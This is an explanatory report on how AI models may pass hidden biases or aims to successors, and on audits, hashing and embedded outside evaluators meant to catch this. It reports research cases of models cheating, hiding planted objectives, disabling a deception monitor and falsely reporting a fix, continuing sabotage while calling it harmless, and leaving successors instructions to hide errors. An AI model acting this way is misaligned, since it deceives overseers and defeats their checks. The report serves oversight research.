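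Traits more complicated than a harmless preference for cats can also pass in this way, at least in part. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained students on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model without this training. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French only if the prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never when the name was a man's, so it had partly learned the hidden condition as well as the behaviour.

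Dubiński and colleagues chose these traits as stand-ins for scheming and secret loyalties, which are much harder to measure. The teacher and student always shared a base model, and the student always showed the trait less strongly than the teacher. This suggests that a trait would fade over several generations if it spread only through unrelated data, but a model that also writes code and grades answers has other ways to pass it on.

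Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since proposed one and also found the effect in all eight new training tasks it tested, including summarising text.

### What auditors have caught so far

If the data can look clean, a developer might instead examine the finished model for hidden aims. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an aim that the researchers had planted.

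Reward models are programs that score answers during training in place of people. The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, which showed that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, even where users would be worse off. The researchers also trained it to hide this aim when questioned. Four teams that knew nothing about the aim then investigated the model.

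| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Could only question the model | More than 70 | No |

Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features people can label. Team 3 didn't use them and in practice never examined the model's internals. It got the model to produce odd phrases and searched the training data for them. The data therefore seem to have mattered more than the weights, although a comparison of four teams that differed in size and experience can't settle that.

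All three successful teams found the same invented documents, about 450 among 4.5 million. A random sample of 1,000 documents would have had about a 90% chance of containing none of them, so the teams needed a good clue about what to search for. The team without access to the data could not narrow down the possible explanations. For instance, it noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for flattery, but could not tell whether someone had simply trained it to behave oddly.

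*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) likewise found that checking the training data helped auditors, while questioning the finished model mostly did not.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the training data, because documents in that data stated the key facts explicitly. If a successor picked up a bias from a million slightly skewed grades, its training data would contain no such documents.

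The January 2026 test by Treutlein and colleagues was closer to Anthropic's normal practice. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

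Some of the sabotage was blatant. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model made the monitor's checks for deception return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem. Yet the automated auditor, working alone, exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually described individual conversations correctly, but averaging thousands of them hid the evidence, because even the benign models misbehaved erratically in various ways. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

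That method would fail on the ministry's model, whose lean never shows in a single conversation. Treutlein and colleagues say that auditors might need to study average performance to catch sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, and that their automated auditor does not yet do this well. They also did not train their saboteurs to hide from auditors, or test the case that matters most for a successor, in which a saboteur recognises the audit and behaves well until it is over.

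Both experiments used models researchers had deliberately compromised. The UK government's AI Security Institute instead looked for sabotage in models Anthropic meant to use. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. In some, the research threatens the model's own continued operation. None of the four Claude models tested started any sabotage.

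Even if every model behaved identically in tests and in real work, one clean run of each scenario would not rule out a sabotage rate of up to about 1 per cent. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they probably could have behaved differently in tests than in real work.

The institute also gave the models work in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the research. This could happen in practice if a successor took over its predecessor's unfinished projects. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that earlier reasoning had planned, it presented its work as harmless in 65 per cent of cases, against 5 to 8 per cent for the two 4.6 models, and the institute doesn't know why.

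| Test | Main result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Three teams with training data found a hidden aim | An aim that no training document describes |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A person with an automated auditor found three saboteurs | Saboteurs trained to conceal themselves, or whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes |
| UK AISI | No model started sabotage in 297 scenarios | Models that behave well only because they recognise a test |

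An audit that finds nothing is therefore decent evidence that no clumsy saboteur tampered with the model, but only weak evidence that no careful one did. Until someone runs these auditing games with saboteurs trained to beat the auditors, developers have good reason to examine how a model was made as well as how it behaves.

### The compiler that infected its own successors

Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers, which translate source code into machine code that a computer can run. They usually build a new version of a compiler with the old one. In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could corrupt all its successors.

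An attacker first changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password the attacker chose. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker makes a second change, which has the compiler add both changes to any compiler it translates. The attacker builds this corrupted compiler once and then deletes both changes from the source code. The source code is now clean, but every compiler built with the corrupted one is corrupted too.

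David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling, and set it out fully in a 2009 dissertation. It checks a suspect compiler, A, using A's published source code, S, and a second compiler, T. T must come from an independent source but can be slow and basic. The tester first confirms that A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S, and then takes three steps.

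1. Translate S with T. The result, X, has different machine code from A, because T translates differently, but it should do exactly what S specifies.
2. Translate S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A doesn't contain Thompson's trick, A and X are both translations of the same source code, S, so they should produce identical output from identical input. A produces a copy of itself when it compiles S, so X's output from S, Y, should match A exactly. If A does contain the trick, Y won't match, because T never added the trick to X. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC.

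T can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date stamped into the file.

An old AI model can influence a new one through training data that looks clean, just as a corrupted compiler can compromise a program whose source code is clean. But exact comparison does not carry over easily to AI models, for several reasons.

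First, a neural network has no source code that specifies what it should do. The nearest equivalent is the training code and data, and reading those doesn't show how the model will decide a permit appeal. Second, even without tampering, two training runs with the same code and data rarely give identical weights. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow over a long run.

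The third reason would remain even if training were perfectly repeatable. Honest graders can disagree about which answer is better, whereas honest compilers must agree on what a program means. A successor trained with a different grader should therefore differ, so a mismatch would prove nothing. Training a frontier model two more times would also be extremely expensive.

A developer could still borrow the idea by comparing behaviour instead of weights. It could train two small successors, one with the old model's grades and one with grades from an unrelated model, and give both the same close calls. Distinguishing 52 per cent from 50 per cent would take about 9,800 close calls per successor, a modest test for a developer. But two untampered training runs might also differ by a point or two by chance, so the developer would need several successors of each kind. It would also have to assume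 that small models inherit a lean the same way large ones do.

### Records, second graders and reruns

These comparisons are of little use if someone can alter the data afterwards. A developer can make that hard to do unnoticed by using hashes, which are short strings of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. The developer calculates a hash for each batch of data when it arrives, includes the previous batch's hash in the calculation, and leaves a copy of the latest hash with someone outside the company. If anyone later changes an old batch, recalculating the hashes gives a final hash that doesn't match the outside copy.

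Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval from more than one person for any change to a dataset, and regular rechecking of the hashes. For model-generated data, they also recommend recording which model wrote each sample. If a developer later finds a fault in the old model, they can then locate everything it contributed, including data that look harmless but could pass on the fault through subliminal learning.

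The records show that nobody changed the data, but they don't show that the data were good to begin with. They also help only if the model in use is the one the recorded training produced. Forethought suspects that companies cannot yet reliably stop someone from swapping a widely used model for another. Banerjee and Aarne add that many of these measures slow researchers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

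A grader from another lineage, one that doesn't share the old model's base or training data, is less likely to favour the same answers. Without replacing the old model entirely, it could regrade a few thousand close pairs each week, and the developer could check whether the disagreements consistently lean one way, as the ministry could with two models in the earlier example. The developer might have to use a competitor's model or a weaker public one, and models from different companies can still share errors. But as with Wheeler's second compiler, a worse checker can still be useful if its faults are different.

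The developer can also let an auditor pick training steps at random and rerun them. For this, the developer saves the model's weights, the data and the settings before and after each step. The auditor checks that the rerun results match the saved ones to within rounding error. This avoids much of the trouble with repeating a whole run, because rounding differences have little time to grow within one step.

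Suppose the training had 100,000 steps and someone tampered with 100 of them. Rerunning 3,000 steps chosen at random, or 3 per cent of the training, would catch at least one of those 100 about 95 per cent of the time. If someone had tampered with only one step, the chance of catching it would be 3 per cent. Storing a frontier model's full state at every step would take enormous storage space, and Banerjee and Aarne say a practical solution needs more research.

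A rerun checks whether the developer followed the recorded recipe. If the old model's biased grades are part of the recipe, the rerun will reproduce their effect. Only the second grader addresses that problem, so a developer that can add only one of these measures to basic records should probably choose the second grader.

### Examining the whole training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes a broader inspection that focuses on post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a base model into a product. Outside assessors would study checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model), the training data, the rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

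Apollo argues that a model may be easier to catch while it is still learning to scheme than afterwards. Early on, it might write out its reasoning about how to game its training, or misbehave while people are watching. More training could remove these signs without removing the aim. Apollo is very uncertain whether this would happen, and nobody has seen such a model emerge in ordinary training. But it argues that the possibility alone is enough reason to start developing the practice of checking for scheming during training.

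It divides the work into three kinds of assessment.

| Assessment | What outsiders would see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | How intermediate versions behave and reason | Competitors could copy a model from large amounts of its reasoning |
| Data inspections | Training examples, tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | Assessors learn secrets about how the developer trains |
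| Process reviews | A log of problems the developer noticed and what it did about them | Nobody knows how much correction is too much |

The process review is the most unusual of these. Suppose testers notice alarming reasoning in a checkpoint, and the developer responds by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it after every alarm may produce a model that has merely stopped writing down what would alarm people. Each correction looks reasonable by itself, so an assessor needs the whole log to see the pattern.

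Apollo acknowledges that developers have far more context about their training runs than an outsider could build up. It also doubts that outsiders would help much with faults that developers already want to fix, such as a broken reward that makes a model less capable. But a busy team has little commercial reason to look for a hidden aim that doesn't hurt the product. A developer that did look and found nothing would also struggle to convince anyone else, because the proof would consist of trade secrets. Assessors who worked with several developers could specialise in scheming in a way that each company's own staff might not.

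The reply about credibility seems stronger than the one about expertise, because outsiders have yet to demonstrate that expertise. Apollo also has an interest in the answer, since it plans to carry out these assessments. But companies with excellent security teams still pay outsiders to break into their systems, because people who work together tend to miss the same things.

The objection that audits would delay a release is weaker, because assessors can work while training continues, whereas tests of a finished model do cause delay. Apollo suggests that developers protect trade secrets by keeping the data on their own computers and starting with an old training run or a short stretch of training between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

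Having outsiders examine an old training run would also test the objection, because the developer could compare their findings with what its own staff recorded at the time. If the outsiders repeatedly found nothing new, the developer would have a good argument for relying on its own experts, at least for finding faults.

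## Letting outsiders check the pipeline: embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The transport ministry can't check whether its model's grades biased the next model, because the developer holds the grading records. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee, might be able to. The evaluator could find the pairs of answers that were close in quality, tally which answers the old model preferred, and have an unrelated model regrade a sample.

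In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators check their pipelines. They were responding mainly to break-ins by AI agents, so neither company designed its programme to counter gradual influence accumulation.

### From a pledge to signed agreements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would begin without waiting for its rivals. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

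On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. The signatories promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*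 (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can discuss other subjects with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, does the work. Only METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio has the lowest, in which evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

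OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement and Apollo's terms at length. In the assignment most relevant to successor models, six Apollo researchers will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models covertly work against the company. They will look at whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tough tests bring it out, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

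Apollo will also check whether a model tries to weaken the controls on its future versions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. There may already be a precedent, since UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, reports that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving its future versions instructions to hide errors from users. It is unclear from the report whether these versions were later models or later copies of the same one.

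METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. In 2027, it will also examine how the company uses the results to decide whether to release a model. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like consulting than auditing.

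| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs and data | Tools on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors, but no model architecture | Apollo: code, data, rewards and checkpoints for agreed models. METR: one large run |
| Staff | Can talk freely, apart from excluded subjects | Apollo: employees OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: work planned into 2027 |
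| Funding | METR took no payment for its November report | OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, but not METR or Transluce |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Apollo: its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence |
| After a bad finding | METR can publish it | Apollo can publish it, and a board committee sees full reports |

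Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) is the source for the details of OpenAI's payments and board committee. It also reports that METR and Transluce may accept computing credits. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that evaluators can stop a training run.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's first phase falls well short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

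OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

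The critics are right about the promise, because employees don't normally need approval before talking to a colleague about their work. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but also noticed that its announcement cites the White House accord and not Altman's pledge. OpenAI is probably complying with the accord, which is much less demanding than the pledge.

For the ministry's question, though, the rewards and training data that Apollo can examine matter more than chat messages. Six people working for four months could put in two person-years, which is a serious effort. The bigger weakness is that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Those claims don't include a slight preference for delegating, and an engineer who noticed one would probably mention it to colleagues on Slack long before anyone wrote a report.

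### Who decides what the public can read

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

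OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. But METR and Redwood Research had less freedom in a pilot at OpenAI that summer. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. The evaluators expected more openness in future.

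Apollo's terms are better. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. But Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before it can publish something it learned from an employee. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Even an evaluator with strong rights may be able to show the public very little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help others go faster, according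 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the report was separate from the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will treat embedded evaluators.

An evaluator who looked for slow influence would probably run into the same problem, because competitors would like to know who grades a developer's training answers, how many of the grades come from an older model and how the rewards work. METR might be able to tell the ministry that it had found a bias but not be able to share the grades.

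The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Measures under discussion include having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second would protect secrets but make developers harder to compare.

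### Business ties and dismissals

Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. It and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would fail. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, called independence and transparency critical, but Anthropic and Faculty were still working out access and reporting in October.

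Financial auditing has stricter rules. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires audit partners to rotate and bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

Nonprofits can have conflicts of interest too. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under accountants' rules METR would probably have to withdraw. The concern about independence is fair, but applying those rules would also exclude many of the few people who know how to do the work.

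Dependence on access is harder to avoid, because a company can decline to invite an evaluator back. For METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, which became six days over three visits. The evaluators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A less scrupulous evaluator could make the same compromises without disclosing them.

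In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

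Public evidence doesn't settle which account is correct. Both could describe the same conduct, since telling an evaluator something useful may mean sharing sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees may now be less willing to raise a vague suspicion with an evaluator, and for years that may be the only sign of a slow problem.

### What outside reviews have found so far

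METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports long before it had an office there. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

Readers can check security flaws more easily than judgements about a model's risk. METR noted in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the section on automated research relied substantially on unpublished evidence from tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

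The November report shows most clearly how inside access can change an estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 and said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

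METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. So outsiders can follow a trend across several generations of internal models, but the result depends heavily on the method, even for benchmark scores. A 52–48 lean would be much harder to measure because nobody has been recording it.

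The company mostly determines what happens after a bad finding. After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Similarly, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5 and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

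The November report also raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed a limit in its own safety policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and the policy and thought the company had already reached the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands. Anthropic still answers the question itself, though METR's work may have made it harder to avoid.

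### What the law can require

Both programmes are voluntary, so either company could end its own. Laws on AI audits are more durable but may not give outsiders as much access to a company.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Their usefulness against slow influence will depend on the standard auditors apply. If auditors check whether a company followed its own safety policy, they will cover training and internal use only where the policy makes promises about them. The interval also matters, because several generations of models could be trained and replaced between two audits. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

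California's proposals on AI auditors mostly cover who may do the work and how independent they must be. Those rules would help with a case like Accenture's, but a list of qualified auditors doesn't oblige a company to admit one. A separate California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state, but it doesn't require an outsider to check them.

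The European Union has the strongest powers. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, demand further information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to source code and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The rules apply to models that companies place on that market, and the Commission can examine how those models were trained through documents and evaluations. Its authority over a model that a company uses only internally is much less certain, and the old model might do its grading before its successor goes on sale.

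Courts can also force a company to disclose internal records. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But such a lawsuit needs an alleged harm, and gradual influence may not produce one that anyone can identify.

### Whether evaluators could catch a slow change

Evaluators have to stay long enough to compare successive models. METR's ongoing access at Anthropic makes this possible. At OpenAI, METR will concentrate on one training run and Apollo will leave after four months, so they are better placed to find a fault in one model than a bias that grows from one model to the next. OpenAI could solve this by inviting both organisations back on the same terms for every major run. Individual evaluators should still rotate, as audit partners do, even though their organisation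 stays.

They also need records that the company can't quietly change. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. This is sensible security, but it means the company still controls the baseline. Evaluators could solve this by holding the outside copy of the records' latest hash and passing it on to the next team.

The evaluators' tools may be the most neglected weakness. METR mostly used the free tokens it received from Anthropic for data analysis, so a Claude model presumably helped analyse evidence about Claude. The Hugging Face investigation involved so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A hidden aim shared by the model doing the analysis and the model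 being studied could also go unnoticed, as with the ratings of Claude conversations.

Having a second model from a different lineage read the training data would help here too. Developers don't want to send that data to a competitor, but they can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines.

Evaluators also need a clear claim to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" goes beyond what the science supports, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that outsiders could prove wrong. For the ministry's problem, a developer could claim that when an older model grades evenly matched answers, no more than 50.5 per cent of its preferences go to the one that suggests delegating. Grading records as large as those in the earlier example would be enough to test this claim.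 Cotra's objection would still apply to hidden aims that nobody has thought to quantify.

Finally, someone must be able to act on a bad result. Anthropic compares its programme to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners are backed by legal powers. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Few companies would let an outsider stop a training run on suspicion alone, and a false alarm could be very expensive. A more realistic contract would let the evaluator trigger a short pause in one activity, such as using the old model's grades, when an agreed measure passes an agreed limit. The board would then have to publish its reasons before resuming that activity. Human graders or another model could do the grading during the pause, so the training run could continue.
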